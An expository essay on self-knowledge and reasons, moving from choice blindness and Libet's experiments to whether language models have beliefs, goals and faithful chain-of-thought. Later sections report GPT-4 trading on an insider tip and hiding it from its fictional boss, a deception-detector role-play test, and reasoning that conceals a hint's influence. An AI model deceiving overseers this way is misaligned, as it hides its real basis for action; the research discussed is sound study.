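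People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including swaps that people later said they had noticed raised the total to no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

People explained choices they hadn't made with about as much detail and confidence as choices they had made. Some of their reasons could not have been true, as when someone who had chosen a photograph of a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Other reasons described the woman they had originally chosen. Someone holding a photograph of a solemn face might say "because she smiled", as we would expect if people sometimes remember their reasons.

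Johansson and colleagues mention the radical conclusion that we should suspect even ordinary explanations, since true and false ones look alike. But this resemblance doesn't show that most ordinary explanations are false, just as the existence of good forgeries doesn't show that most banknotes are forged. A participant who was given the photograph she chose may remember noticing the smile and liking it.

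Other researchers have found choice blindness in shopping, moral judgements and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. It is less clear how often people miss the swap and how often they notice it but don't mention it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about one adolescent in ten spoke up at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

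The most direct challenge comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of each person's choices. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, people identified 84% of the swaps and mistook very few other pictures for swaps. Ten people had never objected, but nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. If they knew that the pictures weren't the ones they had chosen, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

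The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. They widened when a swapped picture appeared, even in trials where nobody objected.

This is good evidence that many people notice swaps without reporting them. Grassi and colleagues call it conclusive, but it doesn't explain every case. When 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original photographs, 26% of the swaps went unreported both at the time and afterwards. Someone who identifies a swap afterwards might instead be remembering which picture they preferred, without having noticed the swap when it happened. The pupil measurements help answer this objection, but not for the swaps that people never reported. The first experiment had only 16 usable recordings of these, and they showed no reliable widening. The original 13% therefore probably understates how often people notice, but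 some people do seem to give sincere reasons for choices they never made.

An interpretivist might say that many of these choices were made for no specific reason. If someone simply prefers one face, and nothing in how they are disposed to choose favours "her smile" over "her eyes", there may be no fact about which was their reason. A realist would expect some state to have caused the choice, but might agree that it wasn't a belief about smiles. Anscombe allowed people to answer "for no particular reason", and participants may avoid that answer because the experimenter seems to expect a better one.

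### When people's reports are reliable

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought psychologists had become too suspicious of verbal reports. In 1980, they argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they do a task. Reports become less reliable when people recall their thoughts later, and when they explain what caused those thoughts, since they may never have attended to the cause.

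Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 6 and says, "Sixty, and forty-two, so a hundred and two." We can check this report against her mistakes. If she says 7 times 6 is 48, we can predict she will answer 108. But if we ask how she came up with 42, she can only say that it came to her, or offer a theory about memory.

Ana's explanation contains both kinds of claim. If she thought "Oh no, Ben" as she reached for her coat, she may well remember that the next day. But she can't know just from remembering the thought whether she would have left without it. When she says "because", she is claiming more than she could have attended to at the time, though she may have good evidence for the claim, such as how her tiredness vanished once she was out of the door. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people might report their thinking more accurately if they were trained and were interrupted while thinking.

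### Whether conscious intentions come too late

Other experiments seem to show that even when people report an intention accurately, the intention had no effect. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. Participants watched a spot circling a clock face and noted where it was when they first felt the urge to move. On average, they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. But electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the readiness potential, starting about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Many people concluded that the brain had decided to move before the person did. Libet thought people could still veto the movement.

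Daniel Wegner argued that the feeling of willing an action is an inference, which we make when we think of doing something and then see it happen. He and Thalia Wheatley had each participant move a computer pointer over a board of small pictures together with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Meanwhile, the participant heard words through headphones. Sometimes the partner forced the pointer to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they had heard "swan" a few seconds before it than if they had heard the word half a minute before or just afterwards.

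The experiment shows that people can be wrong about whether their own intention caused something, but not that intentions cause nothing. A learner driver may think she stopped the car when her instructor actually stopped it with a second brake pedal, but her own pedal still works.

Libet's conclusion depends on what the readiness potential is. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that its early part isn't the result of a decision. Activity in the brain is always drifting up and down at random, and someone who has to move at some point, but has no reason to prefer one moment to another, may move when the drift happens to reach a threshold. In each short interval Δt, the level of activity *x* changes by:

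> Δx = (I − kx)Δt + random noise

*I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to do the task. The term *kx* is a leak that pulls the activity, *x*, back more strongly the higher it gets. If *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, the push and the leak balance when *x* is 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, the activity hovers around 0.2 until the noise carries it to 0.3, at which point the person moves.

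This explains the slow build-up. Single recordings are too noisy to show the readiness potential, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them backwards from there. Activity is always at 0.3 when it crosses the threshold, but well before then it could have been anywhere around 0.2. The average therefore climbs from 0.2 to 0.3, though nobody decided anything when the climb began. Even share prices that moved at random would show the same slope if we averaged them over the weeks before each record high.

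Schurger later refined the model in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*. He argued that the noise in the brain at any instant resembles the noise a moment before, and he drew two new predictions from this and confirmed them. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* cites related evidence that people react faster to a signal when their motor areas happen to be more active. This suggests that high activity makes people readier to move, whether or not they have decided to.

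*Probing for intentions*, an experiment from 2025, describes the role of the readiness potential as still contested. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) compared trials in which participants chose when to skip a long wait with trials in which they were told when to skip. The variation in brain activity from one trial to the next decreased before an action, which suggests that some consistent preparation takes place as well as random drift.

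If Schurger is right, Libet did not discover an unconscious decision half a second before the movement, but we still have to explain what the conscious decision contributes. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* points out that a decision to move now might help produce the movement when activity crosses the threshold, but its role is unclear if the moment of crossing is random.

But the random drift would explain only why people moved when they did. They flexed their wrists at all because they had agreed to, and they would have tapped a foot if Libet had asked for that instead. They formed the intention to flex well before the readiness potential began. Ana's decision to leave is more like agreeing to take part than like picking the moment to move, because she had reasons to go home, while Libet's participants had no reason to flex at one moment rather than another.

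### Changing people's intentions

The best evidence that intentions affect behaviour comes from experiments that change people's intentions, because the two can be correlated for other reasons. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* puts the average correlation between them at 0.53, over 422 studies. But if a woman runs every Sunday out of habit, and says she intends to run next Sunday because she can predict that she will, her statement and her running will be correlated even if her intention has no effect.

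Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group, then compared the groups' later behaviour. Random assignment spreads people with existing habits evenly between the groups, so habit can't explain a difference in behaviour. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, a medium-to-large change, and behaviour by 0.36, a small-to-medium one.

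Prestwich (2015) concludes that intentions do influence behaviour, but less than the correlational studies suggested. The figures don't obviously support the claim that the influence is smaller. If a correlation of 0.53 were entirely due to intentions causing behaviour, raising intentions by 0.66 should raise behaviour by about 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35, which is almost exactly what Webb and Sheeran found. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies covered different behaviours. McDermott (2016) notes that a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau contrasts with Webb and Sheeran's result, so the size of the effect may depend on what people are trying to do.

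Random assignment doesn't guarantee that a treatment changed behaviour by changing intentions. A leaflet about heart disease might strengthen people's intention to exercise and also frighten them, and the fear, rather than the intention, might be what makes them exercise. On Woodward's account, the leaflet would then not be an intervention on the intention, because it affects behaviour by another route.

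Peter Gollwitzer's experiments on planning avoid some of this difficulty. In a typical one, everybody has the same goal, such as eating more fruit, and some people also make a plan of the form "If I am in situation X, then I will do Y." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan links a cue to a response, so the person doesn't have to decide again when the situation arises. They report a meta-analysis of 94 studies with over 8,000 participants, in which such plans raised success by 0.65 standard deviations. In the newest meta-analysis, of 642 tests, effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated to reach the goal.

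These results are hard to explain if what people intend has no effect on what they do. A general increase in effort or excitement wouldn't explain why the form of the plan matters. To test more directly whether the content of a plan matters, researchers could ask people to make equally firm plans about different things. If Ana plans to fetch her coat when Ben arrives, and her friend plans to fetch hers when Carla arrives, we expect Ana to get up when Ben arrives and her friend to get up when Carla does.

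A follower of Stich could reply that the two plans consist of different words, so the words' shapes alone might explain the behaviour. Translation partly answers this. A plan in German looks and sounds nothing like the same plan in English, but a bilingual person should act on either in the same way. "If Ben comes" and "If Ken comes" have almost the same shape, but should make her respond to different people. So it is the meaning of the words to her that predicts her behaviour. This doesn't refute Fodor or Stich, because her brain might turn both translations into one inner symbol. It does show that we would have to group the sentences by meaning to find the difference that matters, which is the main thing List and Menzies's test requires.

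### Rationalisation and its uses

If stated reasons are often wrong, why do people give so many of them? Gazzaniga's group explained the reasons split-brain patients gave using Leon Festinger's theory that people feel uncomfortable when their actions don't fit what they expect, and try to reduce the discomfort. P.S. found himself standing without having decided to, and a reason for standing made sense of it.

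Fiery Cushman argued in 2020 that rationalisation is useful. Instincts, habits and social customs lead people to do many sensible things for reasons they have never worked out. After acting, a person invents beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopts them. Cushman thought this makes the information in a habit available for reasoning. Suppose Ana has always avoided Ben without knowing why. If she tells herself that he makes cruel jokes about her friends, she may have identified what she was responding to. She can then use this belief in situations her habit doesn't cover, such as when someone suggests inviting him on holiday.

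On this account, a false explanation of one action can become a true explanation of the next. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, mention evidence that people in choice blindness experiments come to prefer the option the experimenter swapped for the one they chose. This new preference doesn't explain their original choice, but it might well affect a later one.

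Cushman's argument works best when the original action was a good one. If a habit is foolish, or a shopper picks stockings because they are on the right, the invented reason will preserve a mistake and may make it harder to correct. The account also depends on the invented beliefs and desires affecting later behaviour, so it does not support eliminativism. It fits the view that giving a reason is taking on a commitment, and adds that the commitment affects behaviour causally.

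### From confabulation to eliminativism

Even if people make up the reasons they give, it doesn't follow that they have no reasons. P.S.'s mistake shows only that a wish to stretch didn't make him stand up, not that he had no beliefs or desires. In the stocking experiment, position explains only which pair people chose. To explain why they examined the stockings and pointed at a pair at all, we would ordinarily say that they understood the question and wanted to answer it.

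An eliminativist can reply that this is still folk psychology, and that a better theory would explain the pointing without mentioning desires. That may be so, but the experiment doesn't provide such a theory. It does weaken the argument from introspection, because if people can be sincere, confident and wrong about why they acted, their confidence that they have beliefs and desires is weaker evidence that they do. Still, it is easier to know that one wants something than to know what that desire caused.

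The outsiders' guesses are better evidence for eliminativism than the confabulations are. Folk psychology is supposed to predict what people do, but when Bibb Latané and John Darley described their experiments on emergencies to people who had not taken part, nobody predicted that witnesses would be less likely to help when more people were present. Churchland would expect this failure. But the usual explanation of the effect is that each witness thinks somebody else will act. Psychologists improved the prediction by correcting our assumptions about what people in a crowd believe, and they still explained what people did by their beliefs.

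Realists can accept all of these mistakes, because they never claimed that people have special knowledge of what caused their actions. They also have the most natural explanation of the experiments on plans. Interpretivists can treat a plan as a change in what a person is disposed to do, without positing a separate inner state. For non-causalists, the position of a pair of stockings was never a possible reason for choosing it, so the shoppers' ignorance of its effect doesn't count against their view. Choice blindness is harder for them to dismiss, because people misdescribe what appealed to them about the option they chose.

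### A better test of self-knowledge

To find out how much people know about their reasons, researchers would need to study the same person over many choices. Suppose someone picks one flat from each of 200 pairs, and the flats vary independently in rent, size and distance from work. A researcher can estimate from her choices how much weight she gives each feature. She then says how much weight she thinks she gave each one. One outsider guesses her weights from a general description of the task, and another guesses them after watching all her choices.

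If she does no better than the first outsider, Nisbett and Wilson are right about her. If she beats the first but not the second, she may know her reasons only as a careful friend would, by noticing what she does. If she beats both, she has some other source of information. The result could differ between choices she thinks through and choices she makes at a glance, as Ericsson and Simon would expect.

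The same choices could test realism more directly. The researcher could convince her that the agency had exaggerated the size of every large flat, and see whether she stops favouring large flats while still caring as much about rent and distance. If she did, that would be evidence that one belief can change without the others and that its content affects what she chooses. It wouldn't show whether a separate state of her brain corresponds to the belief.

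## Whether language models have belief-like and goal-like states that drive their outputs

Many people argue that a language model has no beliefs or goals because it is "just predicting the next token". On this view, when a model answers B after a hint that a professor favours B, it does so because training made B the likely continuation of that text, and explaining the answer doesn't require a belief or a goal.

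Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that this argument needs two premises. The first is that the explanation in terms of tokens competes with the mental one, so that anyone who accepts the token explanation has to reject the mental one. The second is that the token explanation is better.

It's doubtful that mechanical explanations of a model's outputs compete with mental ones. Anyone who thinks that arithmetic rules out beliefs in a model has to say that neurons rule out beliefs in people, or explain why the two cases differ. Facts about training don't obviously compete with mental explanations either. A model may predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by reasoning or by remembering the phrase, and we can't tell which from the fact that its developers trained it to predict text.

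The token explanation assumes less than the mental one, but it would have fitted just as well if the model had answered C, so it doesn't help predict what the model will do. If we suppose instead that a model can keep track of what people believe, we can predict that it will pass new kinds of tests of that ability, and we can find out if we are wrong.

Grzankowski and colleagues think that a debunking explanation plausibly does compete with a mental one when a model produces reports of conscious experience. Its training text is full of people describing their feelings, so we would expect it to produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. A similar explanation could displace one that cites a belief. If a model outputs "Balzac married in Berdychiv" only because it has memorised that sentence, it should fail when someone asks where his bride was that day. Memorisation threatens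 the belief explanation because it is a specific rival mechanism that would lead us to expect different answers.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the general argument the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. The argument also leaves out the later training in which developers reward models for things like helpful answers.

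Other sceptics point to models' mistakes. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's injured son because "that boy is my son". Models correctly answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but some give the same answer when the riddle says the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark. We don't conclude that those people can't reason. A mistake counts against an ability only if we can't explain the mistake equally well while granting the ability.

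### Four conditions on a belief

Since facts about training don't settle the matter, researchers have to study trained models. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise them:

- **Accuracy:** the states are mostly true, at least on subjects where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
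- **Coherence:** they fit together logically, so that the system doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** the system represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the states help to produce what the system does.

Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. To train one, they:

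1. label a set of sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false);
2. run the language model on each sentence and record its activations at one layer;
3. train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone, without seeing the sentences;
4. test it on new sentences.

If the probe is accurate, the activations carry information about whether the sentences are true. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if the probe is accurate.

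Probes can be very accurate. In the Othello experiment, researchers trained a network on lists of moves without describing the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could then identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe's findings depend on the categories researchers choose. Later researchers got very different results when they labelled pieces by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by colour.

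### Truth directions

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained an early truth probe on affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on sentences containing "not", so it can't have been reading truth in general. Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests why this might happen. They found two relevant directions. Along one, true sentences differ from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, negation reverses the difference. In a toy version, with one number for each direction:

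| Sentence | General direction | Direction reversed by negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on the first two sentences could learn to add the two numbers. It would classify every affirmative sentence correctly but couldn't tell true negated sentences from false ones, because the numbers for those always add up to 0. A probe trained on all four sentences would learn to ignore the second number.

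Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that in large enough models, a truth direction carries over from one set of sentences to another. Friedman and Duede treat such results as some evidence of accuracy and uniformity, but say there is still no consensus that models have beliefs. A probe might instead be detecting a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being what experts believe. To rule this out, researchers would need sentences that have one property but not the other, such as true statements that most experts once rejected.

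Use is the hardest condition to establish. We can read a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't use them to track its age. A probe might likewise read whether a statement is true from activations that have no effect on the model's output. Millière and Buckner stress that decoding alone shows only a correlation, and that researchers have to change the activations to show that the model relies on them. When Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at choosing the matching verb.

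Marks and Tegmark also intervened on their truth direction and changed whether a model treated a statement as true or false. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but Goldstein and Levinstein still think the evidence on this condition is unclear. One reason for doubt is that a belief should affect more than whether the model treats a statement as true. Suppose a user tells a model that the 9.15 train is cancelled and then asks it to plan a journey. If researchers shift the activations for that statement towards "false", the model should start recommending the 9.15 and stop suggesting that the user ask for a refund, but its advice about the weather shouldn't change.

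### Predicting outputs from one inferred belief

Interpretivists ask whether ascribing a belief to a model predicts what it does, which doesn't require finding a truth direction. Smolin and Wilder tested this on nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players in the party game Werewolf who might be the werewolf, and social science experiments that might come out either way. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, some about probabilities, such as how likely the patient was to have kidney disease, and others about decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

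They then assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. They interpreted *z* as the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient has kidney disease. For each decision, they fitted an equation of this form:

> log-odds of testing = α + β × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Together, α and β set the threshold at which the model is equally likely to test or not, and β determines how sharply the model's choices change around that threshold. If the threshold is 1/3 and β is 4, the model will test 94% of the time when *z* is 0.5 and 6% of the time when *z* is 0.2. If β is 0.5 and the threshold is the same, the figures are 59% and 41%, so knowing what the model believes barely helps to predict what it will do.

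Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. With the best models, the answer to "how likely is this?" alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Adding a second hidden number to the equation didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

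They also checked whether models made the same decision when the same problem was worded differently. Suppose a bet wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. It breaks even when 2*p* = 1 − *p*, so a model should accept it if *p* is above 1/3. The model should make the same choice if the instructions instead say to act when the probability is above 1/3, or say that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed more confidence to place a bet than to make the equivalent decision under another wording. This effect was mostly absent in the strongest models.

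By an interpretivist's standard, this is good evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about simple uncertain events. A realist can find it less convincing, because the model read the whole case each time it answered and so may have estimated the risk from scratch 16 times by the same method, as a risk calculator on a hospital website would. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also tested only one-off decisions, which reveal little about what a model would do over a long task.

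### Planning a rhyme

The best evidence that a goal-like state affects a model's output comes from an experiment on rhyming poetry. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it write the next one. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began that line, its activations contained something corresponding to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the final word and the words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues gave only a few examples, from one model that outsiders can't inspect.

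Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, repeated the idea with a simpler method on 23 openly available models. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they:

1. recorded a model's activations at the end of 85 lines that end in "-ing" words and 85 that end in "-ight" words;
2. subtracted the first average from the second and multiplied the result by 1.5;
3. added this to the activations at a single token, at the end of a new line that ended in "-ing";
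4. let the model write the next line.

After a line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the intervention, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

The researchers also tested whether the earlier words in a line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. Without the first line, the model still tends to complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light". It completed lines written under the intervention with the new rhyme about as often as it completed ordinary lines with their original rhyme. In a similar experiment with questions, changing the planned answer to a noun that begins with a consonant made the models write "a" before the noun more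 often and "an" less often.

These experiments establish something like the use condition, because changing the state changed the output in the way the state's content would lead us to expect. They don't show that a model has already made every choice it later reports. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a game in which a user tells a model to pick a secret number and reply only "DONE". If the text up to that point is the same in every run, so is the model's state. The model may still give different numbers when the user asks for the secret, because the program picks the next token partly at random. In that case, the model had not chosen a separate number for each run beforehand.

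### From plans to intentions

Planning a rhyme may not amount to intending to use it. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams tested two kinds of internal state, function vectors and output features, against conditions based on Bratman's account of intention. A function vector arises when a prompt contains a few examples of a task, and it makes the model perform that task on a new item. An output feature raises or lowers the probability of particular words, such as a planned rhyme.

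Williams concluded that both kinds of state have some of the features of intentions. Each has the function of bringing about what it represents, can be abstract enough that more than one output would satisfy it, and can concern words at least ten tokens ahead. But the states don't clearly involve commitment. When people decide on something, they normally stop weighing the alternatives, whereas a model that plans to end a line with "hat" may still write words that suit "cat". Williams thinks that if these states are intentions at all, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

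Friedman and Duede object that people often keep a backup plan. If Ana intends to leave by the front door, she may stay near the kitchen in case Ben blocks the way. Her backup plan affects where she stands, but she is still committed to the front door. "Cat" might be a backup plan of this kind, or it might be only a second candidate competing with "hat". Researchers could test this by inserting an awkward word halfway through the line. A model with a backup plan should switch to "cat" when "hat" no longer works, and return to "hat" if it can find another way to reach that word.

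*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined both the behaviour and the activations of a model that had to reach a goal on a grid with obstacles. The model's performance varied with the grid's difficulty but held up under changes that didn't affect difficulty. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from its activations, including approximate positions for the model and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map. As the model reasoned, its activations shifted from encoding the general layout towards encoding information relevant to the next move.

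Probing an agent's internal map while observing its behavior can help explain its mistakes. An agent that walks away from the goal may be pursuing it with an inaccurate map, or may not be pursuing it at all. But a probe only reveals what the map contains, not whether the map drives the agent's behavior. A stronger test would change the goal's location in the map without changing the prompt, then check whether the model heads for the new location.

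### Whose goal it is

The goal in the grid came from the instructions, as do many of the goals that language models appear to have. In an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager who received an insider tip. It traded on the tip and then hid this from its fictional boss, although nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov argues that this doesn't show GPT-4 had a deceptive goal of its own. The prompt supplied the role and its objective, and changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the illegal trade. On this view, GPT-4 resembles someone reading out a misleading script, who may deceive the listener without having devised the deception.

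Shkolnikov is right that a goal can drive what a model does even if the model wouldn't pursue it in other circumstances. But he also treats goals supplied by training as coming from outside, and by that standard it is hard to see how a model could have any goal of its own. Few human goals would meet that standard either. Ana may want to avoid Ben only because a friend warned her about him, but the desire is still hers. It seems more useful to ask whether a goal persists when the instructions that supplied it are gone. An employee who chases sales targets at work and never thinks about them at home has the goal in a limited way, but it still explains what she does at work.

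Role play makes it harder to tell whether belief-like states drive a model's outputs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. Gemini assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Models in this test almost always went back to describing themselves as Gemini when researchers told them to stop role-playing. The effect of a prompt that simply told Gemini it was Qwen, another company's model, was much harder to undo. The researchers think this prompt really changed what Gemini believed about itself, and a prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

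A reasonable test of whether a model is putting on an act is to invite it to stop and see whether it does. The test isn't conclusive, because a deceptive model might claim to have stopped while continuing the act.

Even without role play, it isn't obvious whether a belief belongs to the network or to one conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them, but estimates that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict those that followed another. So separate conversations with one network seem to share many beliefs while differing in others, much as a person's opinion may depend on which considerations came to mind that day.

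### Interpreting attitudes as well as concepts

Much research on the inside of language models looks for concepts, and might find, for example, that "kill" and "humans" are both active. David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that this isn't enough, because the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition. A model that assesses loans may represent that members of some group are often refused, and it matters a great deal whether the model believes this or aims for it.

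Chalmers uses the term propositional interpretability for the attempt to identify an AI system's beliefs, goals, suppositions and other such attitudes. Its long-term aim is to keep a running record of the most relevant ones, which he calls thought logging. The record would need separate entries for attitudes that are active at a given moment and those the system has all the time, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. The network's activations encode the first kind, and its weights encode the second.

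Chalmers expects researchers to refine the everyday categories and doesn't assume that those categories will survive. He is willing to speak of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have. This avoids arguments about whether a machine has a mind, but it also makes attitudes easier to attribute. A log of generalized attitudes could be very useful to engineers without showing that the model believes or wants anything in the sense that realists and eliminativists dispute.

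### Belief or mere acceptance

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet a realist's demands on representation because their activations carry information about the world, affect what the models write, and take part in reasoning that follows familiar patterns. The relations between the activations that represent colours and directions also mirror the relations between the colours and directions themselves. Finally, training selected these states for something like the reasons that evolution selects traits, which is roughly what Dretske required. But Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

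Friedman and Duede argue that even if all this is right, looking inside a model won't show that it has beliefs, because the states found there might be acceptances. In Bratman's sense, people accept something when they treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not they believe it. A barrister, for example, may accept in court that her client is innocent. Acceptances guide behaviour, concern many subjects and have to be reasonably consistent, so they can meet much the same conditions as beliefs. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances also depend on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are far too coarse to detect this difference. They would start from a model's behaviour and vary its prompts, its tools and how much of the conversation it can use.

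A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't distinguish belief from acceptance. But researchers can compare a probe's readings across contexts, which might resolve ambiguities in the model's behaviour. Suppose a model says in a quiz that a certain mushroom is edible but won't say so to someone who is about to eat it. It may have stopped treating the claim as true, or it may still treat it as true but require more certainty before giving advice. If the probe gave the same reading in both contexts, that would support the second explanation. If the reading fell when the stakes rose, although the evidence was the same, the state would look more like acceptance.

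Friedman and Duede don't reject such tools. They compare studying models to research on fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Scientists discovered how the fish filter signals from prey only after watching them hunt and then imitating those signals in experiments. Behaviour could likewise suggest which internal differences to look for in models.

### Changing one state at a time

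Ramsey and colleagues argued that a network has beliefs only if they are functionally discrete, meaning that one belief can change or have an effect without the others. The rhyme experiments come closest to meeting this requirement. Researchers changed the planned rhyme at a single token, and in the example above the line still began with "Soaring above". In one model, two small components accounted for most of the effect, and they contributed little when the model answered questions. But a planned rhyme isn't a belief, and Maar and colleagues didn't measure how much else their intervention changed.

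Researchers could tell a model what Inspector Clouseau knows, that the hotel is closed and the train isn't running, and let it conclude that the butler is lying. They could then use the insertion test, taking the activations that carry "the hotel is open" from a second prompt and putting them into the first run, and do the same with "the train is running". If the two beliefs are discrete, inserting "the hotel is open" should change what the model says about the hotel but not about the train. The effect on its conclusion should depend on which belief it used:

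| What the model relied on | Hotel changed | Train changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hotel | Not lying | Lying | Not lying |
| Only the train | Lying | Not lying | Not lying |
| Either would have been enough | Lying | Lying | Not lying |

The last row is ambiguous in the same way as Ana's case. The belief about the train may have influenced the answer all along, or it may have had no effect until the researchers changed the other belief. To find out which, they would have to trace whether information about the train reached the answer in the original run.

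This would test beliefs that the model forms while reading. Ramsey and colleagues were more concerned with the lasting knowledge stored in a network's weights. To test that, researchers would have to alter the weights so that a model no longer treated Berdychiv as the place where Balzac married. Its answers to Frankish's follow-up questions about the wedding should then change too, while everything else it says about Balzac should stay the same.

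## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

When a researcher hints that a professor favours B, a model may write three paragraphs about the subject matter and then answer B. The answer depends on those paragraphs if different paragraphs would have led to a different answer. The paragraphs disclose the basis of the answer if they state what it depended on. Researchers use the word "faithful" for both properties, but a text can have one without the other:

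| | The text discloses what the answer depended on | The text omits or misstates it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the text | A model works out 17 × 6 by writing "60 + 42" and answers 102. If someone changes the 42 to 48, it answers 108. | The hint tilts the model's argument towards B, and the argument leads to B but never mentions the professor. |
| The answer doesn't depend on the text | The model answers B because of the hint. Asked why, it writes that it followed the professor. | The model answers B because of the hint. Asked why, it writes a justification from the subject matter. |

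A self-explanation written after the answer always belongs in the bottom row. A chain of thought comes before the answer but can belong in either row, because the network may already favour B so strongly by the end of the question that nothing it writes afterwards changes the answer.

### Cutting, editing and rewriting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised several tests of dependence and tried them on a large model of the time, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They:

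- cut the reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer at once;
- put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there;
- reworded the reasoning;
- replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.

In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the sentence they had changed.

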